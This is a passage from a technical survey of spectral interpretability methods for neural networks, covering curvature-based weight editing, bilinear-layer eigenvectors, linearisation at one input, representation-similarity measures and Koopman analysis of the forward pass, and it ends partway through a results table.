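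Updates sometimes briefly overlapped with the principal directions more than chance would predict, and these spikes often came before a fall in accuracy. To test the connection, Yang and colleagues varied how much of one Qwen3-8B update lay in the principal directions, keeping its size fixed. Accuracy on a tool-use test fell as that share increased. Adding a component in the principal directions did much more harm than adding one in a random subspace. Large singular values can thus identify directions in which a model is easily damaged, even if useful learning takes place elsewhere.

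One can also take the SVD of the change in weights during training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning came from the largest term in this SVD, although that term did not account for most of the change's squared size. The largest singular value therefore marked the most useful direction, but that direction's share of the squared size was smaller than its share of the improvement.

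### Ranking by loss curvature

The example at the start of this section suggests ranking directions by their effect on the loss. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, do this with an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each MLP matrix W, record the input vectors a and the gradients g of the loss with respect to the outputs.
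2. Average aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
4. Write W as the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Rank the pairs by λᵢμⱼ, the estimated curvature of the loss when that part of the weights changes. Keep the highest pairs and set Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest.

An SVD pairs each input direction with one output direction. This method allows every combination, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million pairs instead of 4,096. The ranking does not use Cᵢⱼ, so a large component of the weights can rank last.

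Merullo and colleagues expected low-curvature pairs to store memorised text. The loss on a memorised passage is very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but these changes differ from passage to passage, so the curvature in each direction can be low when averaged over all passages. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the others has an average curvature of 0.1, which is a tenth of the average for a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage.

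They edited three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping pairs that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. The table compares this edit with deleting small singular values and with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove.

| Edit | Training passages still recited | Famous quotations still recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
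| Low-curvature pairs removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The SVD did about as well as the curvature method here, after the researchers searched for the best layers and settings. Curvature had a clearer advantage in two other tests. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the SVD edit. In an image model that had memorised false labels, both edits reduced recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit and only to 67.8% with the SVD edit.

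The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. After the edit, OLMo-2 7B's scores were 95–106% of their original values on logical reasoning tests, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original solution but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

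Merullo and colleagues cannot tell whether the model memorised arithmetic or calculated it with precise mechanisms that it uses for few other inputs, because either would produce low average curvature.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the heads of companies but hardly changed on the most common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city. LASER had the opposite effect in GPT-J, where removing small singular components from late MLP layers made rare facts easier to recall. The experiments used different models and questions, but they also removed different parts, since a component that is small in the matrix can have high curvature and a large one can have almost none.

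## Can spectral methods handle nonlinear layers?

Spectral methods can describe some nonlinear layers exactly, but not the MLPs in most current language models. Researchers have tried changing the MLP so that eigenvectors describe it exactly, but this requires a different network. They have also tried studying one input at a time and averaging over many inputs, but both approaches lose some information.

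### Why singular vectors do not pass through an MLP

If an MLP had no nonlinear function between its input matrix W₁ and its output matrix W₂, it would amount to the single matrix W₂W₁, and we could decompose that product like an OV matrix. The nonlinear function prevents this because it acts on each neuron separately, while singular vectors usually mix many neurons.

Consider a layer with two ReLU neurons and the input matrix

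W₁ = [[2, 1], [2, −1]].

Its right singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 0) raises both neurons by 2, while (0, 1) raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The table shows how the neurons change when we add (0, 1) to three different inputs.

| Starting input | Activations at the start | Activations after adding (0, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
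| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Without the ReLU, the change would be (1, −1) every time. With it, the change depends on the starting input.

The SVDs of W₁ and W₂ therefore give directions that the layer reads from and writes to, but they do not show which input directions lead to which output directions.

### Decomposing each matrix separately

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, treats each SVD term of GPT-2's MLP matrices as a detector joined to an effector. Its Subspace Contribution Analysis score measures each term's direct causal contribution to the model's prediction. Their method, Native Network Anatomy, finds the dominant terms orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network.

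However, a term from either matrix describes the computation on only one side of the nonlinear function. A term of W₁ has its detector in the residual stream and its effector among the neurons, and the reverse is true for W₂. The same limit applies to the MLP directions in *Beyond Components*.

A term σuvᵀ of W₂ contributes σ(v·a)(u·γ) directly to a token's logit, where a is the vector of neuron activations. This is the same formula as for GPT-2's "fire" vector, and it still holds because the nonlinear function is applied before W₂. But it does not show which inputs to the layer the detector v responds to. In the two-neuron layer, for example, no single input direction describes a detector that subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's. The detector computes 2x₂ when both neurons are active, 2x₁ + x₂ when only the first is, and zero when neither is.

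*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* measures how much of an MLP's output lies along the left singular vectors of its output matrix. In four of the five layers it lists for Gemma-2-2B, each vector captured on average only 1.2–1.6 percentage points more of the output's squared length than a random direction. The paper's alternative is to divide the matrix into blocks of neurons, typically 512 each, and decompose each block separately. The resulting directions captured 11–17 percentage points more than random ones.

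This comparison favours the blocks. With the default settings, the comparison uses 36 directions per MLP. Singular vectors of one matrix are perpendicular, so 36 of them can each capture at most 1/36 of the output on average, or 2.8%, and they captured about half of that. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so many of them can capture the same large component. The blocks also depend on the arbitrary order in which the neurons are stored.

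The paper does make one allowance for nonlinearity. Gemma's MLPs, like Llama's, have two branches, and the branch with the nonlinear function gates the other. The other branch's matrix failed the paper's tests until the researchers multiplied each of its rows by the average activation of the corresponding gate. Because it uses only the average, this correction is the same for a gate that is always half open as for one that is fully open for half the inputs and closed for the rest.

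### Layers made of products

Removing the nonlinear function from the gate leaves a bilinear layer, which only multiplies the two branches. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that eigenvectors can describe such a layer exactly. Its neurons compute

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and an output matrix then maps the result back to the residual stream. A neuron with weights w and v computes (w·x)(v·x), which equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The layer's output along any chosen direction u is a weighted sum of such products, so it equals xᵀQx for a single matrix Q.

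Because the same x appears on both sides, only the symmetric part of Q matters, and we can replace Q with the average of itself and its transpose. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so the output along u is

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no interaction terms. The formula holds for every input, and computing it requires only the weights.

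For example, suppose one neuron computes x₁(x₁ + 4x₂), another computes x₂², and the output adds them. The sum of their matrices is [[1, 4], [0, 1]], and its symmetric part is

Q = [[1, 2], [2, 1]].

The eigenvalues are 3 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so the output is 1.5(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)². The output is 6 for the input (1, 1), all from the positive term, and −2 for (1, −1), all from the negative term. For (1, 0), both terms contribute, and the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

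The input (−1, −1) also gives 6, because squaring removes the sign. An eigenvector therefore responds to a pattern and its exact opposite, but only weakly to an input that partly matches both.

The eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix Q do not depend on the neuron basis, because any set of neurons that computes the same function gives the same Q. They still depend on how we measure length, as the spectrum of a QK matrix does. Stretching the input space changes the eigenvalues, but not how many are positive and how many are negative.

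The method requires choosing an output direction. If none is obvious, a researcher can flatten the two input dimensions of the layer's three-dimensional array of weights into one and compute an ordinary SVD. Each term of the SVD pairs an output direction with its own matrix Q. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5.

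### Digits, clothes and a known answer

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to classify images of digits or clothes, and used the unembedding direction of each class as the output direction. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each class were large. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tended to match features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in place of the top stroke. For clothes, the leading eigenvectors detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

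Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by just 0.01%, so large eigenvalues were a good guide to which eigenvectors mattered in this case. However, the task is easy, and simple patterns can solve much of it.

The clear pictures depended partly on adding noise to the training images. Without it, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on isolated pixels near the edge. Moderate noise made them look like parts of digits and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%.

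The isolated pixels were a real weakness. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used its eigenvectors to design patterns that would make it mistake other digits for a chosen one. In a network trained without noise, such a pattern worked even when it covered only edge pixels that were active in less than 1% of images. Shuffled versions had weaker effects. This is causal evidence that the eigenvectors reflect how the network classifies images. Studying the weights also exposed a problem that ordinary images would rarely reveal.

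They also tested the method on a task with a known answer, from an interpretability challenge. The network had to recognise images that resembled one picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. The trained bilinear layer had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, and the others shown had magnitudes of at most 0.04. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue looked like the target picture. The task suits the method unusually well, though, because squaring the match between an image and the eigenvector gives a large value for both the picture and its negative. The researchers also had to train a bilinear network because they could not use the method on the challenge's original one.

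### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit in a six-layer bilinear language model trained on children's stories. The circuit reverses sentiment after words like "not" and "never". They used SAE features to describe the input and output of one MLP. One output feature, which they call "not-good", raises the scores of positive words such as "nice" and "safe". It activates when a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature are both present, and neither is enough alone.

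If x₁ is the strength of the negation and x₂ that of the negative sentiment, the simplest such rule is the product

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The two squares cancel when only one of the two features is present, and only the positive square remains when both are present with equal strength. If the two features are perpendicular unit vectors, the matrix for this rule has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. The matrix for "not-good" had two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. When the "not-good" feature was active, these two terms alone predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.76.

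But neither eigenvector in the simple rule is a feature, because each mixes negation with sentiment. Although the eigenvectors split the computation into independent terms, we understand it through the features. Pearce and colleagues could recognise the circuit because an SAE had already supplied features for negation and sentiment. They acknowledge that they picked this example because it was clear.

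A broader test covered three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted the strength of an active SAE feature with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75. These correlations depend heavily on the SAE. In one model, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error and effect on the model's loss changed by only about 10%.

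### What bilinear layers cost

Bilinear layers make language models slightly worse for a given amount of data. In Pearce and colleagues' six-layer models, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the gated layer used in Llama. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same (1.337 and 1.336) because bilinear layers are faster to compute.

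*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports a similar result at 500 million parameters, where a model with bilinear MLPs and a modified form of attention needed about 4% more data. Allowing for flaws in the comparison, the author estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes another activation function and reports that it performs as well as SwiGLU while keeping the useful structure of bilinear weights.

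The larger obstacle is that existing models do not have bilinear layers. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default, and obtaining a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues describe a possible shortcut. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is z·sigmoid(βz), which becomes linear as β falls to zero. They gradually lowered β in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change. This increase is fairly small, but the procedure produces a new model, whose eigenvectors may not describe the original.

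Depth is another problem. One bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree 2, two in a row compute one of degree 4, and ten compute one of degree 1,024, even ignoring attention and normalisation. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that the full array of weights for a deep network can be too large to write out, and works with the smaller arrays of the separate layers instead. The eigenvectors described here also cover only one layer at a time.

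### Fitting a quadratic to an ordinary layer

Another option is to keep the ordinary network and approximate it with a quadratic function. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive formulas for the least-squares polynomial approximations of ordinary and gated MLPs. They then compute the eigenvectors of the quadratic part. In their experiments, the quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the networks' outputs, even at the end of training.

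That figure sounds high, but ReLU itself is close to quadratic for typical inputs. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic approximation to ReLU(z) is about

0.20 + 0.5z + 0.20z²,

which explains 97% of the variance. At z = −4, however, it gives about 1.4 instead of zero. A good average fit can therefore hide large errors on unusual inputs, and which inputs count as unusual depends on the distribution chosen for the fit.

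### Freezing the network at one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, avoids approximation error by studying one input at a time. Many nonlinear operations multiply a vector by something that depends on the input. ReLU multiplies each entry by 0 or 1, normalisation multiplies the whole vector by a scale factor, and attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights. If we run the model once and then hold these multipliers at the values they took, everything left is linear. The final output vector y is then

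y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token and Jᵢ is a matrix. This requires a model without constant terms in its layers, as many recent ones are.

In the two-neuron layer, the input (0, 1) activates only the first neuron. Holding that activation pattern fixed gives the matrix [[2, 1], [0, 0]], which correctly sends (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its only input-side singular vector with a nonzero singular value is (2, 1)/√5, which is not a singular vector of W₁. The input (1, 1) activates both neurons, so the matrix for that input is W₁.

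Golden tested the method on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The linear maps reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is essentially rounding error. Computing them took 10 to 20 seconds for an eight-token prompt, and each prompt needs its own maps.

More than one linear map can reproduce the output exactly at a given input. Suppose a bilinear neuron computes x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), so the output is 6. Holding x₂ fixed gives the linear map 3x₁, while holding x₁ fixed gives 2x₂. Both give 6, but each depends on a different variable. The gradient, (3, 2), includes both effects, but applying it to the input gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Golden holds the gates and attention weights fixed, which is a reasonable choice, but the resulting map cannot show why a gate opened or why a head attended to a particular token.

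Most of the resulting matrices had one dominant singular value. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is 1 for a matrix with only one nonzero singular value. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading left singular vectors corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors corresponded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some words with no clear connection to it. The left vectors' match with likely next words is partly automatic, because the tokens' contributions to the output together determine the prediction. If each token's matrix has one dominant term, the token's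 contribution lies mostly along that term's left singular vector.

Golden also used these maps for steering. Applying a map computed for "The Golden Gate" to the prompt "Here is a painting of the" led Qwen 3 8B to continue with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden gives one such example for each of three models. A matrix with one dominant term sends almost every input along the same output direction, so this may be much like adding a fixed steering vector.

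### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier attempt replaced the single input with a whole dataset. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for directions that matter to the next layer, working backwards from the end of the network:

1. Compute the principal components of a layer's activations, drop those with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
2. For many inputs, compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to the whitened activations.
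3. Stack these gradients into one tall matrix and compute its SVD. The right singular vectors are the new directions.
4. Drop directions with singular values near zero and scale the others by their singular values.

The third step is equivalent to finding the eigenvectors of an average gradient outer product, summed over the features of the next layer. Because of the whitening, the final features do not depend on the coordinates of the hidden layers, even if those coordinates are stretched or sheared.

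Unlike principal component analysis, the method drops a direction with high variance if the next layer does not read it.

The researchers compared the two methods on four kinds of network:

| Network | Where the Local Interaction Basis did better | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on addition modulo 113 | 3 irrelevant features in the middle layer, against 14, across five models; fewer connections needed through attention | features generally no easier to interpret; fewer connections through the MLP in only three of five models |
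| Small image classifiers | fewer connections needed in every layer of all five models | – |
| TinyStories-1M, a very small language model | fewer connections needed through attention and MLP layers | – |
| GPT-2 small | slightly fewer connections needed in some layers | features no easier to interpret |

The clearest success was with the image classifiers. In each layer, one direction separated animals from vehicles, while principal component analysis spread this distinction over several directions. In the final layer, the single direction distinguished the two groups almost as well as the whole network did (an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946). When the researchers set the activation along this direction to the average for the correct group, accuracy over the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Accuracy rose because this gave the network part of the answer, but the increase confirms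 that the network uses the direction to tell the groups apart.

In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, as the principal components did. A random sample of the other directions had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for large language models. They suspected it failed because it returns no more directions than the layer has dimensions, while language models may represent more features than that.

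Two of the researchers, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, later developed parameter decomposition, which allows more terms than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that VPD also accounts for the nonlinear functions, because it evaluates terms by their effects on the complete network's output.

### What each method holds fixed

The methods differ mainly in whether they need no data, a distribution of inputs or a single input.

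| Method | What it holds fixed | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| SVD of each MLP matrix | the weights only | the link between input and output directions |
| Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer | the weights only | the option of studying an existing model unchanged |
| Quadratic approximation | a distribution of inputs | accuracy on unusual inputs |
| Local Interaction Basis | a sample of data | differences between inputs, and any features beyond the number of dimensions |
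| Equivalent linear map | one input | how gates and attention would respond to a different input |

The two-neuron layer shows how much this choice can matter. The SVD of W₁ gives (1, 0) as the most important input direction, while linearizing the network at an input that activates only the first neuron gives about (0.89, 0.45). Suppose the inputs are already whitened and are equally likely to activate both neurons, only the first, or neither. Averaging the gradients as in the Local Interaction Basis, with the two neurons as the next layer's features, then gives about (0.98, 0.21), which is not the top direction in any of the three cases.

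## Do the same spectral structures recur across samples, seeds and models?

Some spectral structure recurs across samples and training runs, but it is more often a subspace, a covariance matrix or a list of eigenvalues than a set of individual directions. Independently trained networks also use different coordinates, so to compare them, researchers have to align them first or use a measure that does not depend on coordinates.

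### What recurrence can show

A direction can be independent of the coordinates and still be an accident of one estimate or one training run. Yao and colleagues ask for evidence across training runs for this reason. Researchers make three kinds of comparison:

- Comparing samples of data tests the estimate. If two halves of a dataset give different principal components, there may be too little data, or the eigenvalues may be nearly tied.
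- Comparing training runs tests whether the data and the training procedure determine the structure. Another random seed may give a weight matrix quite different singular vectors.
- Comparing models with different training data or architectures tests whether the structure is more general.

Networks can share dimensions without any training, so recurrence does not prove that a network learned the structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores how widely each dimension of a network's representation recurs in other networks. The average score was 0.196 for 162 trained networks and 0.223 for untrained networks compared with one another.

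### Comparing activations without a shared basis

In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to compare layers whose neurons do not correspond. The method runs the same inputs through two networks and uses an SVD to keep the directions that explain most of each layer's variance, typically 99%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, whose activations correlate most strongly. It repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is the average correlation across the pairs.

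The CCA step gives the same score after any invertible linear change to either layer. The SVD step limits this invariance to rotations and uniform rescaling, because stretching some directions more than others can change which ones pass the 99% cutoff.

Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected in 2019 that a measure unaffected by every invertible change can be useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally turn its activations into those of any other such layer, so all layers look identical. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear version is

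CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The rows of X and Y are the two layers' activations for the same inputs, with each neuron's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotation and uniform rescaling don't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others can. CKA compares every principal component of one layer with every principal component of the other, and weights each squared correlation by the product of the two components' variances.

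For example, suppose a, b and c are uncorrelated signals with variance 1, and the two neurons in one network carry 3a and b.

| Signals in the second network | Average canonical correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 3a and b, in rotated coordinates | 1 | 1 |
| a and 3b | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3a and c | 0.5 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the CKA score is almost perfect although the networks share only one of their two signals. This is an advantage if b and c are noise, but not if the networks' outputs depend on them. CCA has the opposite weakness, because it gives as much weight to a tiny noisy direction as to a dominant one.

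When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds, CKA almost always matched each layer with its counterpart, while the measures based on CCA usually failed. But CKA, like principal component analysis, gives more weight to high-variance directions. Frances Ding and colleagues found in 2021 that it could stay high after they deleted low-variance components that a classifier needed.

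The right measure also depends on how training constrains the coordinates. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another, so the second matrix can undo any invertible change to the compressed vector. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that independently trained linear autoencoders reliably agreed on the subspace under every training procedure tested. CKA was reliable when training used weight decay, small starting weights, or one matrix for both steps. These procedures favour solutions that differ only by a rotation, which does not affect CKA.

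### Rainbow networks

Weights are harder to compare than activations, because each layer's weights refer to the coordinates of the layer before. In work first released in 2023, Florentin Guth and colleagues proposed the rainbow model, which aligns networks one layer at a time:

1. The first layers of two networks both read the original image, so researchers can compare their weights directly.
2. The same images go through both networks, and an SVD gives the rotation that best matches their first-layer activations.
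3. This rotation puts the second layers' weights into common coordinates, and the procedure continues with the next layer.

For example, the first layers of two networks could store the same two signals in opposite orders. The input weights of the second layer could then have covariance diag(4, 1) in one network and diag(1, 4) in the other. Their leading directions would be perpendicular before alignment, but alignment would make the covariances identical.

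The model treats each neuron's input weights as an independent draw from a distribution whose covariance is learned in training. If the rows of W are the input weights of n neurons and have mean zero, this covariance is approximately WᵀW/n, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of W. So two networks can share their leading singular vectors after alignment even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that even wide networks do not converge on the same neuron basis.

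Guth and colleagues tested the alignment on ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, trained on ImageNet photographs. After alignment, wider networks matched each other more closely, and the weight covariances had low rank. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the researchers drew new weights from normal distributions with the learned covariances. The resulting networks performed about as well as trained ones.

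This is some of the best evidence that the singular structure of weights is reproducible, because a network built from the covariances alone still worked. But the CIFAR-10 networks used fixed wavelet filters and learned only how to combine their outputs. A normal distribution is also fully determined by its mean and covariance, so the model would not capture a small set of specialised neurons like those that carry subject–verb agreement in Llama.

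### A universal subspace for weights?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace at each layer, largely regardless of their task or starting weights. To find this subspace, they stack the corresponding weights of many models, subtract an average, compute an SVD and keep the leading directions. They then project a model's weights onto those directions and test whether the model still works.

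The collections include 500 LoRA updates to Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 Llama 3 models. Projecting five vision transformers left out of the analysis onto 16 directions lowered their accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%. For nine language tasks left out of the LoRA analysis, the average score rose from 55.8 when the researchers used 50 other updates to find the subspace to 66.1 with 150 and 72.3 with 450. The original models scored 73.7.

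These results are useful for compression, but a common starting point explains much of the agreement. All the LoRA updates modify the same model, and the Llama models are all fine-tuned from one pretrained network. The published algorithm also subtracts an average for each feature, not the collection's average weight matrix. If each model's weight matrix is the pretrained matrix W₀ plus a small change, most of W₀ remains after this subtraction, and the "universal" directions are close to the leading singular vectors of W₀.

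Comparing independently trained transformers would be a stronger test, but the algorithm matches only the shapes of their weights. So two transformers that compute the same function in rotated residual streams could appear to have unrelated subspaces.

The best test on independently trained networks uses nine ResNet-50 image networks, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. For each of five test datasets, Kaushik and colleagues projected that dataset's network onto a subspace computed from the other eight. When the subspace kept 80% of the variance, the projected networks averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

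The shared directions in this experiment describe only the small spatial patterns inside the filters. A 3 by 3 filter has nine numbers, so its patterns span at most nine dimensions. After its first layer, ResNet-50 has 36 convolutional layers with 1 by 1 filters and only 16 with 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter is a single number, so the projection cannot lose any of it. The result supports the older observation that image networks learn similar local patterns, but it does not show that they connect their channels in similar ways.

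Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not prove universality and that the LoRA analysis depends on how each update is split into its two factors. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a kind of data to generate, calls the evidence for shared subspaces preliminary.

### Sparse features after a rotation

If training leaves the coordinates of the residual stream largely undetermined, a dictionary trained on one network should fail on another unless the two networks' coordinates are aligned first. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, tests this on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds.

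An SAE trained on one copy usually failed to reconstruct another copy's activations. Depending on the layer, it explained between −211% and 75% of their variance on average. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. After the researcher applied the rotation that best matched the two copies' activations on the same text, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

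This is good evidence that the overall geometry of the activations recurs up to a rotation, but much weaker evidence about individual features. Random Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance also gave reconstruction scores of 94–98%, so a successful reconstruction may require only a matching covariance.

The post also argues that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. Their distance from the identity matrix is √(2 × 512) = 32, as expected for random rotations, and their eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle as a random rotation's would be. But shifting every coordinate by one position, with the last moving to the front, would also pass both tests. A third test rules out simple reorderings, though other structured rotations remain possible.

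The SAE directions from different copies had a surprisingly high average best-match cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 before any alignment. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 16,000 unrelated directions would typically be only about 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and barely changed during training, in which case we could infer little about the models from the high similarities.

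### The forward pass as a dynamical system

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, avoid matching directions and look for eigenvalues that describe how a model changes its activations from layer to layer. They treat depth as time. At one token position, the residual stream vector x changes according to

x_next = x + u + m(x + u),

where u is what the attention heads write and m is the MLP, including its normalisation. They treat u as an input from outside, because it carries information from other positions.

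This update is nonlinear, so it has no matrix whose eigenvalues one could compute. The Koopman operator avoids this problem by acting on measurements of the state instead of the state itself. It maps a measurement g to a new measurement, the value g will have after the next step. The operator is linear even when the update is not, because the next value of a sum of measurements is the sum of their next values.

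Suppose a layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁, 0.8x₂ + x₁²). No matrix acting on x₁ and x₂ alone can compute this, but if we also track x₁², the three measurements (x₁, x₂, x₁²) change according to the matrix

A = [[0.5, 0, 0], [0, 0.8, 1], [0, 0, 0.25]].

Its eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The measurement x₂ + 1.82x₁², for instance, shrinks to 0.8 times its value at each layer. An eigenvalue with magnitude above 1 would mean growth, and a complex one would mean rotation.

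The list of measurements is called a dictionary, although it need not be sparse like an SAE's. Replacing the measurements with linearly independent combinations of them only changes the basis, so A keeps its eigenvalues, as an OV matrix does under a change of basis.

The choice of dictionary determines which eigenvalues of the Koopman operator appear. A dictionary with only x₁ and x₁² gives 0.5 and 0.25, and adding x₁³ also gives 0.125. All three are eigenvalues of the operator. A dictionary with only x₁ and x₂ is not closed, because the next value of x₂ is not a linear combination of the current measurements. The best-fitting matrix is then only an approximation, and it depends on the data.

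### Recovering the eigenvalues

Dhor and Chen estimate A by least squares from M examples of a layer's input, attention output and result. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and with the eigenvalues suitably matched, the largest error is at most

K κ √((N + log(1/δ)) / M).

Here N is the number of measurements, and K depends on the size of A and on the data. The condition number κ is 1 if the eigenvectors of A are perpendicular and grows as some of them become nearly parallel. The proof has three steps:

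1. Averages over M examples approach their true values at a rate of 1/√M.
2. The least-squares estimate of A depends smoothly on those averages, so it converges at the same rate.
3. By the Bauer–Fike theorem, changing a matrix by a small amount moves its eigenvalues by at most κ times that amount.

Four times as much data should therefore halve the bound. Dhor and Chen also prove that no other estimator can have a faster guaranteed rate. But the theorem assumes a closed dictionary. If the dictionary isn't closed, there is an additional bias that more data cannot remove.

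The tests used WikiText and dictionaries of 32 measurements, built from principal components and random waves. Convergence was measured by splitting each sample in half and comparing the two sets of eigenvalues. In all three models, the two sets agreed more closely as the amount of data, M, increased. In Qwen3-8B, the largest difference fell as M^(−0.506), close to the predicted rate, but the median difference fell more slowly, as M^(−0.338). In GPT-2 small, the largest difference fell as M^(−0.286), so halving it took about 11 times as much data.

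The two halves could agree and still both be wrong, because they use the same imperfect dictionary. For GPT-2 small, the prediction error was 30% as large as the measurements being predicted. The eigenvalues also depend on how attention is treated. When Dhor and Chen first removed the part of u that they could predict from x, the eigenvalues moved by 5.2 to 9.1 times the difference between the halves.

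In a check that did not depend on agreement between halves, the logarithm of the residual stream's length was added to the dictionary. The largest growing eigenvalue was then close to the factor by which the length actually grew per layer: 1.137 against 1.111 in GPT-2 small, 1.107 against 1.077 in Gemma-2-2B, and 1.291 against 1.326 in Qwen3-8B. The method can therefore recover a real property of the forward pass, though this one is easy to measure directly.

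### Stable eigenvalues, unstable modes

The eigenvectors of A are called Koopman modes. To test whether they affect the model's behaviour, Dhor and Chen translated the modes with the largest estimated contribution to the answer into residual stream directions, then ablated them in layer 9 of GPT-2 small during the IOI task. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names this removed.

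| Directions removed | Principal components | Koopman modes | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% | at most 7% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% | at most 7% |

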